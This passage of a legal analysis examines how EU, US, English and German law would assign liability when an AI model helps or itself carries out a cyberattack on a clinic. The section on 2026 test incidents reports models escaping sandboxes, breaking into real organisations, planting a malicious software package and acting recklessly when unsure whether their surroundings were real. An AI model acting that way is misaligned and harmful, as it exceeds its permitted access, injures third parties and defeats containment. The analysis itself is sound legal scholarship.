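Lawyers disagreed about how far the judgment reached. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, read it as limited to life-sustaining medical devices with a raised risk of early failure. In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety* took the reasoning to extend to other products. The ruling gives the wider reading some support, because it introduces pacemakers with the words "such as". But the Court also stressed how vulnerable pacemaker patients are, and few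 AI products are life-sustaining. Recital 30 of the new directive leaves the dispute open. It allows a finding of defect based on the production series to take account of particularly high safety expectations, and its example is again life-sustaining medical devices. The patient would have to argue that people expect similarly high safety from an AI model.

Even if that argument succeeds, *Boston Scientific* will help the patient more on defect than on causation. The insurers in that case claimed the cost of operations that doctors performed because of the risk of failure, so it didn't matter whether a pacemaker had failed. The clinic's patient, however, suffered an injury that could only have come from an actual break-in. Proof that every copy of the model has weak safeguards does not establish that those safeguards failed when the criminal used it. For that, the patient has to rely on *Sanofi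 Pasteur* and Article 10(4).

### How a developer can rebut the presumption

The developer can challenge the presumption before the court applies it, by showing that proof is not excessively difficult or that the alleged defect is not likely. Recital 48 lets the developer contest every element of the claim. If the court still applies the presumption, Article 10(5) allows the developer to rebut it.

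The developer could rebut the presumption of a defect in variant A by having an independent team replay the criminal's requests, with many variations in wording, and show that the safeguards almost always refuse them. Its original 3% score would help very little because it came from such a weak test. The developer would have to run the stronger test it skipped before release, and the result might confirm the patient's case.

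The developer has more ways to rebut a presumption of causation. The criminal's computer might contain a working attack program that predates the account with the developer. Hospital records might show that a power failure had already closed the ward. In variant B, the agent's log might show that it entered the clinic's network but changed nothing, and that a separate intruder encrypted the files an hour later. Each is a specific alternative explanation that the developer can document. A general claim that AI systems are complicated and many things could have gone wrong would only support the patient's argument that proof is excessively difficult.

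### The state-of-knowledge defence

A developer that cannot disprove the defect may still escape liability through the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). It must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer bears this burden from the start, apparently at the full national standard of proof. Under Article 11(1)(c), a developer need only show it is "probable" that the defect did not exist at release, but Article 11(1)(e) does not contain that word.

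The leading judgment on the defence is *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. The British act implementing the 1985 directive made the defence depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission complained that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, since a producer could escape liability by following the usual precautions in its industry. The Court of Justice dismissed the complaint. The Commission had cited no British judgment that misread the directive, and nothing suggested that British courts would fail to interpret the act in line with it.

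The Court nevertheless interpreted the defence strictly. The standard is the most advanced knowledge at the time, regardless of industry practice or what the particular producer knew. That knowledge must have been accessible, but the Court left national courts to work out what that means. The Advocate General in the case, Giuseppe Tesauro, had said that a European producer should know of research published in English in an international journal, but that it might be unreasonable to expect it to know of a study published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. The new directive adopts the Court's test in recital 52, which refers to the most advanced objective knowledge accessible.

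Producers seldom succeed with this defence. In 2006, BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, supported keeping it but acknowledged that producers had rarely used it and had won with it even less often.

National courts have also disagreed about what a producer must be unable to discover. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court considered claims by people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions before a screening test was available. It rejected the defence because experts already knew that some blood carried the infection, even though nobody could tell which bags did. In 1999, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because the available test could not detect such a recent infection.

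Under the English approach, AI developers would have great difficulty using the defence, because they have known for years that models can have skills that tests miss. A developer could answer that knowing models may have hidden capabilities is much vaguer than knowing that an identified virus is present in some of the blood supply. That distinction is fair for a novel capability but weak for intrusion, which developers routinely test for because they expect models to become good at it.

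### Elicitation techniques published before release

A published technique that the developer did not try will usually defeat the defence. Whether the developer had heard of it or its competitors used it makes no difference. AISI and Irregular published their findings on larger token budgets in March 2026, in English and free of charge, so a developer that released its model in January 2027 would struggle to argue that they were inaccessible. Article 11(1)(e) also contains no exception for expense. The test is whether anyone could discover the defect, so an accessible technique counts even if it is expensive.

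The defence can still succeed if the published technique would not have revealed the defect. The developer would have to prove this, ideally by applying the technique to the model version it released. In variant B, for example, every known method for drawing out intrusion skills might confirm that the agent can break into a system when told to, but not reveal that it sometimes does so unasked. In that case, the relevant knowledge is about tests of the agent's behaviour during ordinary tasks.

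Accessibility will cause more argument than it did in 1997. Language is a much smaller barrier now that a model can translate a paper in seconds, so Tesauro's Manchurian study might count as accessible today. A technique that another AI company keeps secret is not accessible, but one that circulates in a private chat group of people who break safeguards for fun is harder to classify, particularly if the developer's own security staff are members. If a government institute tests the model and confidentially tells the developer about a weakness, the developer cannot plausibly claim that the weakness was impossible to discover.

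### Techniques invented after release

Suppose the developer offers the model on its own servers from January 2027, and the outside team invents and publishes a new method in April that raises the success rate to 45%. Under the 1985 directive, the method would have been irrelevant, because only knowledge at the time of release counted. The new directive also counts knowledge from "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and Article 4(5) defines control to include the ability to supply software updates. A developer that runs the model on its own servers remains in control because it can change or withdraw the model at any time.

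Because the article joins the two periods with "or", a developer could argue that it need only prove that the defect was undiscoverable at release. But Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the argument would defeat the purpose of adding that period. In *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, Wagner (2024) interprets the new directive as still holding the manufacturer to what it could foresee, but moving the relevant moment to when it loses control of the product.

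On that reading, the date of the injury matters. The defence can succeed if the criminal attacks the clinic in March, before anyone has invented the method. It should fail if the attack comes in August, because the developer has had four months to discover the problem. The directive gives no grace period, so an attack on the day after publication is a hard case. A court might say that the defect was discoverable but that no developer could have acted in time to prevent the injury, and the dispute would then be about causation. Knowledge that emerges only after the injury should not count, even though the developer still controls the model, because nobody could have used that knowledge to protect the patient.

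Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one appears later. The developer might also cite this rule, but it is little help against a new test that reveals what the existing product could already do. The developer has a stronger argument if the outside team's method adds ability of its own, for example by connecting the model to a specialised program that does most of the hacking. The 45% score might then reveal little about the model as released, although a court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

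Once a defect is discoverable, the developer has good reason to fix it. According to Recital 51, the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. But under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot argue that a product was safe at release if it later became defective because it lacked a safety update within the manufacturer's control. Wagner finds the two provisions hard to reconcile and concludes that the directive does imply a duty to update. He also notes that it does not adopt the wider duties in product safety law to monitor products after sale. A developer therefore need not show that it searched for new elicitation methods, but it bears the risk that an accessible one existed.

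It is less clear whether a developer remains in control of a model that customers download. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and under recital 51 a manufacturer would not be liable if its customer ignored a safety update. But if the developer offers no correction, it probably remains in control because it could supply one.

In some countries the defence may not be available. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets member states keep such exclusions. Member states can also add exclusions for specific types of products if the public interest justifies it. A country that wanted stricter liability for advanced AI models could therefore try to remove the defence for them, after notifying the Commission and waiting up to six months for its opinion.

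### Criticisms of the presumption

One complaint is that the conditions are too vague. The insurer HDI Global points out that the directive's articles neither define technical or scientific complexity nor list the products lawmakers had in mind. The factors in recital 48 partly fill this gap, and a fixed list of products would soon have been out of date. The vagueness of "likely" is harder to defend. The legislature could have written "more likely than not" if it meant that, and courts must now work out a threshold on which many cases will depend.

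The IADC, an international association of defence lawyers, objects that the presumption can reverse the burden of proof even for a defendant that has met its disclosure duties. The presumption is meant to apply even then, because disclosure does not help a claimant who cannot make sense of the documents. Whether "reversal" is a fair description depends on how courts assess likelihood. If they weigh all the evidence together, the claimant still loses whenever a defect is no more than 50% likely, so the objection is exaggerated. If they assess likelihood in two stages, the objection is close to the truth, because the developer can lose even when the court thinks there was probably no defect.

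Scholars disagree about how strict EU product liability is. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, argues that the old regime was strict because it replaced fault with defect and limited the available defences, and that easing the claimant's burden of proof now makes it stricter still. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly describes the EU's recent reforms and proposals as an early shift towards stricter liability for high-risk systems. Wagner, however, thinks the regime was never as strict as its supporters claimed, because deciding whether a design is defective involves much the same weighing of costs and benefits as deciding negligence. Courts still have to do this weighing when a presumption applies, and the presumption only changes who loses if the facts remain unclear.

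Critics can also expect national courts to apply the presumption differently. Even within France, the courts in *Sanofi Pasteur* reached three different results on largely the same evidence. Article 10(4) could reduce one source of divergence by replacing national standards of proof, which range from just over 50% to near-certainty, with a common "likely" test. That will work only if courts give "likely" the same meaning, and a German judge used to demanding near-certainty may find 55% hard to accept. National courts can refer the question to the Court of Justice, but that takes time. Mr W's family sued in 2006, and the Court ruled in 2017.

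## Res ipsa loquitur and inferring fault from the accident itself

The EU presumptions do not help a patient who sues under American or English law. The nearest tool there is the much older doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which allows a court to infer negligence from an accident even when nobody can say exactly what the defendant did wrong.

### The falling barrel

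In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the defendant's warehouse and injured a man in the street. No witness could explain why it fell, and the defendant argued that he could not be liable without direct evidence of carelessness. Chief Baron Pollock disagreed, saying that sometimes "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence" (quoted in Bryan Casey, *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, 2019). Barrels rarely fall out of warehouses when the people handling them take care, and the owner can find out what happened far more easily than a passer-by.

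In its traditional form, the doctrine has three elements:

- the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence;
- the defendant controlled the thing that caused it; and
- the claimant did not contribute to it.

The requirements about control and contribution are meant to rule out other culprits. If a customer's workers were moving the barrel when it fell, somebody was probably careless, but not necessarily the warehouse owner. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, no longer lists the two as separate requirements in its general version of the doctrine. Under that version, a jury may infer that the defendant was negligent if the accident is of a type that ordinarily results from the negligence of a class of people to which the defendant belongs. A claimant's own carelessness now usually reduces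 the compensation instead of defeating the claim.

In most US states, the doctrine creates a permissible inference. The claimant can reach a jury without direct evidence of carelessness, but the jury may still find for the defendant, even if the defendant offers no explanation. In some states, the doctrine creates a presumption. California's presumption shifts the burden of production, so a defendant that presents no evidence loses on negligence. If the defendant presents evidence of proper care, the presumption disappears and the jury weighs all the evidence, including any inference of negligence from the accident itself. The claimant keeps the burden of persuasion throughout. Casey reports that virtually every state recognises the doctrine, though South Carolina is an exception.

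### An unconscious patient and several defendants

The control requirement is hard to meet when several people could have caused the injury. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendectomy with pain near his shoulder that developed into paralysis. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or with what. The California Supreme Court let him use res ipsa loquitur against everyone who had been in charge of him or of the equipment that might have injured him, and called on them to explain the injury. At the retrial the judge held them liable, although those who had been present testified that they saw nothing that could have caused it.

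*Ybarra* is controversial because it can make innocent people pay. Its best justification is that the defendants were a team looking after a helpless patient and would otherwise have gained from keeping quiet. Courts have mostly confined it to similar medical cases. The companies behind an AI agent, such as a model developer, an app maker and a cloud provider, are harder to treat as a team. They may have contracts with each other, but none has taken the clinic's patient into its care. The argument for applying *Ybarra* to them would be stronger if each blamed the others and together they held all the logs.

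### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

American law applies similar reasoning to defective products. Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, often called the malfunction doctrine, a claimant need not identify a specific defect if the incident:

- is something that usually happens because a product is defective; and
- did not result entirely from other causes, such as misuse or damage after the sale.

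If a new toaster catches fire the first time its owner uses it, a court can infer that something was wrong with it when it left the shop. The inference is much weaker for a ten-year-old toaster that someone has repaired twice.

Section 3 only permits a court to infer a defect, whereas the EU's rule on obvious malfunctions requires the court to presume one. Neither rule establishes that the manufacturer was careless. Casey presents the conditions in section 3 as a rough statement of res ipsa loquitur in general, which blurs the distinction between a defect and carelessness. This is partly excusable because he argues that most American tests for a defective design are in effect negligence tests. But the distinction matters in an elicitation dispute, because a model can malfunction even after excellent testing.

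A claimant can use section 3 only if the AI system is a product. American courts have often treated software as a service or something intangible, though they generally accept that software built into a car is part of the car. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI allowed product liability claims about the design of the company's app to proceed, which suggests that chatbots can qualify as products too.

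### The Toyota ruling

The best-known software precedent comes from the litigation over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated by themselves. Ida St. John, who was 83, crashed her 2005 Camry in Columbus, Georgia, in April 2009. According to Claims Journal (2013), her case was due to be the first of the consolidated federal injury cases to go to trial. She testified that she had stopped at a stop sign outside a school, and that the car "just went wild" when she took her foot off the brake. It hit a sign and a tree and ended up against a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She said the car kept going faster even though she kept braking. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal.

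Her experts had examined Toyota's source code. They described how corrupted memory could stop the part of the software that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle stuck in position. But a stuck throttle would not make a car waiting at a stop sign take off. The experts needed a fault that could open the throttle from idle, and they had no admissible evidence of one.

One of them, the software expert Michael Barr, had found a candidate, a "Full Throttle Bug" that he believed could open the throttle wide even from a full stop. He submitted a supplementary report on it in August 2013. In *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California struck out the report because it arrived after the deadlines for expert evidence. He accepted that reviewing millions of lines of code was an unenviable task, but said that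 this did not excuse the delay. He later barred the experts from discussing the bug at all, because they could have tested it and had not.

Even so, Judge James Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, allowed two claims to go to trial, design defect and failure to warn. Georgia law, which governed the case, does not require a claimant to specify the exact defect. Georgia courts had already allowed claimants to use circumstantial evidence of manufacturing defects when direct evidence had disappeared through no fault of their own, for example when a tyre blowout destroyed the part that might have been faulty. Selna predicted that the state's supreme court would apply the same reasoning to a software design.

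The main reason was that the Camry's software kept no record of its failures. If it had kept one, Selna explained, a record showing no faults would have supported Toyota. Without one, the failure to find a fault was "merely inconclusive", and he would not require the claimant "to trace the untraceable". The jury could also consider evidence that the code was too complex and departed from standards that two other large carmakers used, that safer designs were available, and that Toyota's files contained unexplained reports of sudden acceleration.

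Toyota objected that Georgia courts refuse to treat a malfunction as proof of a defect. In one of the cases it relied on, a truck's brakes had failed, but the cause could have been a bad repair or an overloaded trailer. Selna replied that the malfunction was certain in those cases and only its cause was in doubt, whereas here the parties disputed whether the car had malfunctioned at all. If the jury believed St. John about the pedals, it would rule out driver error, the only competing explanation. That reply is not quite sufficient, because ruling out driver error shows only that something went wrong with the car. Showing that its design was to blame still required the expert evidence about the code.

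Other judges have required more. In *Justice v. Ford* (2012), about a Ford that caught fire in its owners' garage, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia held that where jurors cannot infer a defect from ordinary experience, an expert must testify that a defect existed and caused the failure. The owners' expert would not say so, and they lost without a trial. Selna acknowledged that this decision would have ended St. John's case if it had bound him. His ruling is one trial judge's prediction of state law, so no other court has to follow it.

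The ruling is also less useful for proving carelessness than writers on AI sometimes suggest. Selna dismissed the negligence claim because Georgia does not recognise a separate claim for negligent design. The inference that survived was one of defect, in the style of section 3. Casey cites the litigation as an example of jurors applying res ipsa loquitur, but the $3 million verdict he relies on came from an Oklahoma jury in a different case.

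The ruling still has lessons for AI claims. A developer can expect a court to give weight to the claimant's failure to explain what went wrong if its agent keeps complete logs, but not much if it keeps none. The judge excused St. John's experts from testing what nobody could test, but not from testing the bug, so a claimant whose expert could test a theory should make sure the expert does. In an elicitation dispute, an expert who has access to the right model version but only speculates about what better prompts would have revealed is in the same position as Barr and should expect the same result.

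### Data logs as evidence of what a robot did

Casey argues that logs make res ipsa loquitur particularly suitable for robots. He was responding to scholars who feared that negligence law would break down because nobody could find the fault in millions of lines of code or in a neural network. He points out that courts have always decided whether a driver was careless by judging the driving, without needing to understand the driver's brain. They can judge a robot the same way, usually with better evidence, because a self-driving car continuously records its surroundings and its own movements.

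Casey's evidence is from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report every collision. Between January 2014 and September 2018 they reported 120, of which 86 happened while the car was driving itself. Investigators assigned responsibility in all 86 without examining the software, and found the car at fault in only two. None of the cases went to trial. Casey would turn this practice into a legal rule. Investigators would first look for evidence that a human was negligent, and if there was none, the court would infer that the robot was at fault. If the cause remained unknown, the manufacturer would have to produce evidence that cleared it or risk paying.

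The Californian record is weaker support than it looks. Many of the collisions were simple, such as a human driver running into the back of a stationary test car, and settlements in easy cases don't show that hard ones would settle too. Roads also have traffic rules and a century of experience, so almost anyone can tell from a recording who should have given way. There is no comparable experience of AI agents working on computer networks. Casey acknowledges that none of the decisions formally used res ipsa loquitur. His proposed rule also doesn't allow for accidents that are nobody's fault, though he accepts elsewhere that some are.

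The most important limitation for an elicitation dispute is that a log of the accident records what the agent did but contains nothing about how the developer tested the model months earlier.

### A doctrine that depends on the judge

Another objection is that judges have so much discretion over res ipsa loquitur that a claimant can't know in advance whether it will work, as English medical cases illustrate. In *Cassidy v. Ministry of Health* (1951), a man went into hospital with two stiff fingers and came out with four stiff fingers and a useless hand, and Lord Justice Denning thought this called for an explanation from the hospital. In *Ratcliffe v. Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority* (1998), a man suffered unexplained nerve damage after a spinal anaesthetic and lost, and Lord Justice Hobhouse said that res ipsa loquitur was not a principle of law and raised no presumption. In *Thomas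 v. Curley* (2013), a surgeon damaged a patient's bile duct some distance from the site of an uncomplicated gallbladder operation. The Court of Appeal upheld the patient's claim because the injury called for an explanation, but said this had nothing to do with res ipsa loquitur. In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court declared the doctrine expired.

Some of this disagreement is about the label, since a judge can infer negligence from circumstances under any name. But judges still have to decide how surprising an injury must be before a defendant has to explain it. Surgeons can cause known complications without being careless, and judges would be similarly reluctant to treat every serious AI error as a sign of negligence. One advantage of this discretion is that it lets a court help a claimant who would otherwise lose only because the defendant holds all the information.

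An English defendant can also defeat the inference by proving that it took reasonable care, even if it cannot explain the accident. An AI developer would use its elicitation record to do this. A patient who relies on res ipsa loquitur because they cannot obtain the record may therefore still end up arguing about it, though the developer would then need to produce it.

### The elements in the clinic example

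In variant A, the inference fails. Criminals regularly shut down hospitals and clinics, with or without AI, so a shutdown does not suggest that a model's developer was careless. The criminal also chose the target and gave the orders, even if the model ran on the developer's servers. The patient did nothing to contribute, but that alone does not support the inference. Section 3 leads to the same result, because a criminal attack is not the kind of incident that ordinarily results from a product defect.

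The patient could better support an inference that the developer was at fault by describing the accident more narrowly. Instead of saying only that a clinic suffered a cyberattack, which suggests nothing about the developer, the patient could say that a model its developer had advertised as safe attacked the clinic in response to a plain request. To support that description, the patient first has to obtain the logs of the criminal's chat with the model. Those logs may be direct evidence that the safeguards failed, in which case the patient has less need of an inference.

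Variant B is much closer to the falling barrel. A customer asks an agent to compare the prices of medical supplies, and it breaks into a clinic. An employee who did that would be at fault, and most people would suspect that whoever built or supervised the agent had been careless. But few jurors know how often a carefully built agent does something like this, as they know from experience how barrels behave, so the patient would probably need an expert to testify that it does not ordinarily happen when developers take care.

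Control is easy to show if one company trained the model, built the agent and ran it on its own servers. If an app maker gave another company's model the tools it used to break in, each company can blame the other, and both can blame a customer who supplied stolen passwords. A court that required exclusive control might refuse to infer fault by any of them. Under the Restatement's more flexible approach, the patient could argue that this kind of break-in ordinarily results from the carelessness of whoever decides what an agent may do.

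If the court infers fault from the accident in variant B, the patient does not have to specify whether the developer was careless in training the model, limiting its access, monitoring it or testing it. That makes compensation easier to win, but the court may never decide whether five attempts without tools were an adequate test. To infer poor testing in particular, the court would have to treat the gap between the two scores, 3% and 45%, as the event that needs explaining.

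### AI models that entered real systems during tests

Several real incidents in 2026 resembled variant B, except that they happened during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

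The models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

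If one of these organisations sued for negligence, it would have a good argument that a supposedly sealed test does not ordinarily reach strangers' computers unless someone has been careless. Anthropic itself named precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. The inference of negligence depends on how much more often such intrusions happen when the people in charge are careless than when they are careful. The rarity of the affected runs, six of the 141,006 in the original review, therefore does not settle whether anyone was careless.

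Identifying the negligent party is harder. Irregular, a security company that has also worked with AISI, supplied the test environment. Anthropic wrote the instructions and deliberately ran the models without the cyber safeguards it ships with its products. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, said that neither had known about it, and acknowledged that either could have caught it. It also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which describes how it investigates failures and is not an admission of legal liability.

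Under a strict control requirement, each company could argue that the other had control. But *Ybarra* fits these facts unusually well, because Anthropic and Irregular were working together on one procedure and held the transcripts. The outsiders were almost as helpless as a patient under anaesthetic, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed the intrusion. Some outsiders had weak passwords or exposed web pages, which might reduce their compensation but would not show that the testers had been careful.

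The inference would change if the testers had meant to connect the model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given it access. Because no containment had failed, a claimant would have to argue that granting access was careless, that AISI supervised the model badly, or that Anthropic had trained it badly.

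The four incidents support an inference of careless containment, not under-elicitation. A developer can test its model's capabilities thoroughly and still be careless about where it runs the tests. In these incidents, the models had tools, ran without cyber safeguards and worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run, which is a far more demanding test than five attempts without tools.

The incidents do raise a question about tests of behaviour, as opposed to skill. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that found the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It said its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits. When Anthropic built one afterwards,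 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

These figures show that a test could expose the behaviour, but somebody first had to think of the test. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that view, but the view may well be correct. If even careful developers often miss such behaviour, an incident is poor evidence of negligent testing. That excuse is weaker for a developer that released an agent in January 2027, after Anthropic had published the scenario.

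The September assessment also shows a problem with Casey's idea of letting the robot speak for itself. In July, Anthropic had concluded from its models' written reasoning that they attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real barely changed what it did, unless the evidence was unambiguous. A court can rely on an agent's log for the commands the agent sent, but it should be much more cautious about the reasons the agent gave for sending them.

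### How much a gap between two scores proves

The clinic's patient might ask a court to infer poor testing from the gap between the developer's 3% figure and the outside team's 45%. Whether that inference is reasonable depends on how often such gaps appear after careful testing.

Suppose that 20% of 1,000 developers under-elicit, and that a large gap later appears in 70% of those cases. (In the other 30%, the model had little hidden capability, or nobody found it.) Of the 200 developers that tested poorly, 140 will have a large gap. If a gap also follows 20% of careful testing, because of later inventions or bad luck, 160 of the 800 careful developers will have one too. Poor testing then accounts for 140 of the 300 gaps, so a gap raises the probability of poor testing from 20% to about 47%, and the patient narrowly loses under the American standard of more likely than not.

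If careful testing leaves such a gap only 5% of the time, 40 careful developers have one. Poor testing then accounts for 140 of the 180 gaps, or about 78%, and the patient wins. If *b* is the share of developers that test poorly and *c* is the share of careful developers that have a large gap, the probability of poor testing given a gap is 0.7*b* / (0.7*b* + (1 − *b*)*c*).

| How often a large gap follows careful testing | If 10% of developers test poorly | If 20% test poorly | If 40% test poorly |
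|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 47% | 70% |
| 10% | 44% | 64% | 82% |
| 5% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 96% |

If 20% of developers test poorly, the patient passes the 50% standard of proof only if fewer than 17.5% of careful tests leave a large gap. To reach the 90% standard that some scholars attribute to continental courts, that share of careful tests would have to be below about 2%.

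The doctrine's traditional wording can be misleading here. Even if a gap "does not ordinarily happen" after careful testing, it may be weak evidence of poor testing if poor testing is even rarer. If only 1% of developers tested poorly and 5% of careful tests left a gap, there would be about a 12% chance that a developer whose testing left a gap had tested poorly.

The patient has a stronger case if the outside team used only methods that were available at release, because newer methods can make even a careful developer's result look low. The court should also disregard the part of the 42-point gap between the team's result and the developer's that extra attempts could explain, which is up to 23 points.

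Selective reporting can also mislead a court. If an outside team retests 20 carefully tested models and each has a 5% chance of showing a large gap, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A team that publishes only its most striking result can make a careful developer look negligent. The developer should ask how many models the team tested and what it found in the others.

None of these percentages comes from real data. To estimate how often careful developers miss capabilities, researchers could choose a sample of released models and have independent experts grade the original tests using only the elicitation records. A separate team would then retest every model with the methods available at its release. The experts would have to grade the tests before seeing the new scores, because knowing what a test missed makes it look worse. The sample would need to be fairly large, because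 if 2 out of 20 careful tests left a large gap, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to over 30%, which covers most of the table.

Even a reliable rate would describe only developers in general, and Wright argues that courts want grounds for believing something about the particular event. The patient would therefore still need evidence about this developer's test, such as its failure to use tools. An expert could combine that evidence with the rate by estimating how often tests like this one miss this kind of capability. But if the rate for careful developers is unknown, a court that infers negligence from the gap alone is guessing which row of the table applies.

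## Shifting the burden onto a party that failed to test or keep records

When evidence is missing because the defendant destroyed it or carelessly failed to create it, some courts may resolve the uncertainty against the defendant. The rules on destroyed evidence are old and fairly settled. The rules on evidence that was never created are less settled, and elicitation disputes usually involve this second problem, because the complaint is that the developer never ran the test that would have produced the evidence.

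### Destroyed records and tests nobody ran

Spoliation is the destruction or concealment of evidence. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as if they were of the finest quality. Modern courts call this an adverse inference, an assumption that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed or hid it.

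US federal courts limit the inference for electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit that was under way or expected, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. The court can then repair the harm to the other side, but it can presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. German law has a similar rule for documents that a party removes on purpose, and German courts have extended it to careless destruction, sometimes reversing the burden of proof.

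Suppose the developer in the clinic example ran an informal trial with tools, saw 40% success, and deleted the transcripts after the patient's lawyer wrote to it. A court could easily justify an adverse inference. If the company's systems had erased the transcripts automatically after 90 days, before the attack on the clinic, an American court would probably do nothing, because the developer had no reason yet to expect a lawsuit.

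California courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof instead of only allowing an inference. In *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), a lawyer failed to preserve a client's car, and without it the client could not prove her claim against the carmaker. The court made the lawyer prove that his carelessness had not harmed her. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* advises plaintiffs' lawyers to ask for jury instructions that shift the burden in the same way when a property owner loses evidence.

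None of these rules clearly applies to a developer that ran only the weak test and kept every transcript. Such a developer destroyed nothing and withheld nothing that would trigger the directive's presumption on non-disclosure.

Section 630h of the German Civil Code, which covers only medical treatment, has separate rules for missing records and missing tests. If a doctor did not record an important step in the treatment, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. If the doctor failed to order a medically necessary test, the court presumes that this failure caused the injury, but only if the test would probably have shown something that called for action and ignoring that result would have been a gross error. The rule on missing tests is a useful model for elicitation because it requires the patient to say which test was missing and what it would have shown. The outside team's 45%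 result would help establish what the missing test would have shown if the team used methods available at release.

### The fowl-pest decision

Outside medicine, German law on careless manufacturers starts with a case about vaccinated chickens. In November 1963 a vet vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest. The disease broke out within days, killing more than 4,000 birds, and the farmer had to slaughter over 100 more. Laboratories found bacteria and live virus in bottles from the same batch, which a public institute had inspected and released the month before. An expert thought the bacteria had probably got in while staff filled the bottles by hand, but nobody could establish whether anyone had been careless.

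In *Hühnerpest* (1968), a farmer sued a vaccine manufacturer over an outbreak of fowl pest. She had no contract with the manufacturer, so she would ordinarily have had to prove that it was at fault. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, held that she had to prove only that the vaccine was defective and had caused the outbreak. The manufacturer then had to show that it was not to blame. The court reasoned that a producer organises and supervises its own production, while an outsider cannot tell whether a defect came from bad management, one worker's slip or a flaw nobody could have foreseen. The producer should therefore bear the consequences if the cause stays unknown.

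The manufacturer tried to clear itself with an expert who called its methods "not unsatisfactory" and said they met normal requirements. But he also recommended improvements, including a better workbench for filling bottles and regular checks of the room for germs. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled against the manufacturer, finding that these improvements were not far-fetched, technically excessive or too expensive, and might have kept the dangerous vaccine out of the bottles. An AI developer could lose in the same way if it proved only that five attempts without tools were common practice.

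The court at first left open whether a small family business would also have to disprove fault. In 1991, after a restaurant's food gave wedding guests salmonella, it held that even a small business must do so, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law — Product Liability (Produkthaftung)*, a collection of translated German cases. A start-up with ten employees could therefore face the same burden as a large AI company.

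The reversal of the burden of proof covers only fault. In 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a patient after a ceramic part of their hip prosthesis broke. The law firm FGvW's *Product liability: German Federal Court of Justice on burden of proof requirements* explains that even if the whole series had been potentially defective, that defect would not have caused the patient's injury.

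A German clinic with ruined servers would rely on the fowl-pest rule. The rule helps more in variant B than in variant A, where the main dispute is whether the model was defective.

### The exploding bottles

The German bottle cases deal directly with producers that did not check their products well enough. In the first, from 1988, a company refilled reusable bottles with lemonade, and one exploded and injured the claimant's eyes. The bottle might have cracked before or after it left the factory, and the claimant would normally have had to prove that it cracked before. According to a summary by the University of Texas School of Law, the court held that where a defect typically arises within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer may have to show that it arose later, and must be able to produce data on this.

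German lawyers call the underlying duty *Befundsicherungspflicht*, roughly a duty to secure findings. In 1992 the court held that the producer must run a control procedure that establishes the condition of every bottle and keeps faulty ones out of use as far as technically possible. The producer need not list the result for each bottle, and the court rejected some commentators' reading of the duty as one of record-keeping. A missing check can therefore shift the burden even if the company's paperwork is perfect.

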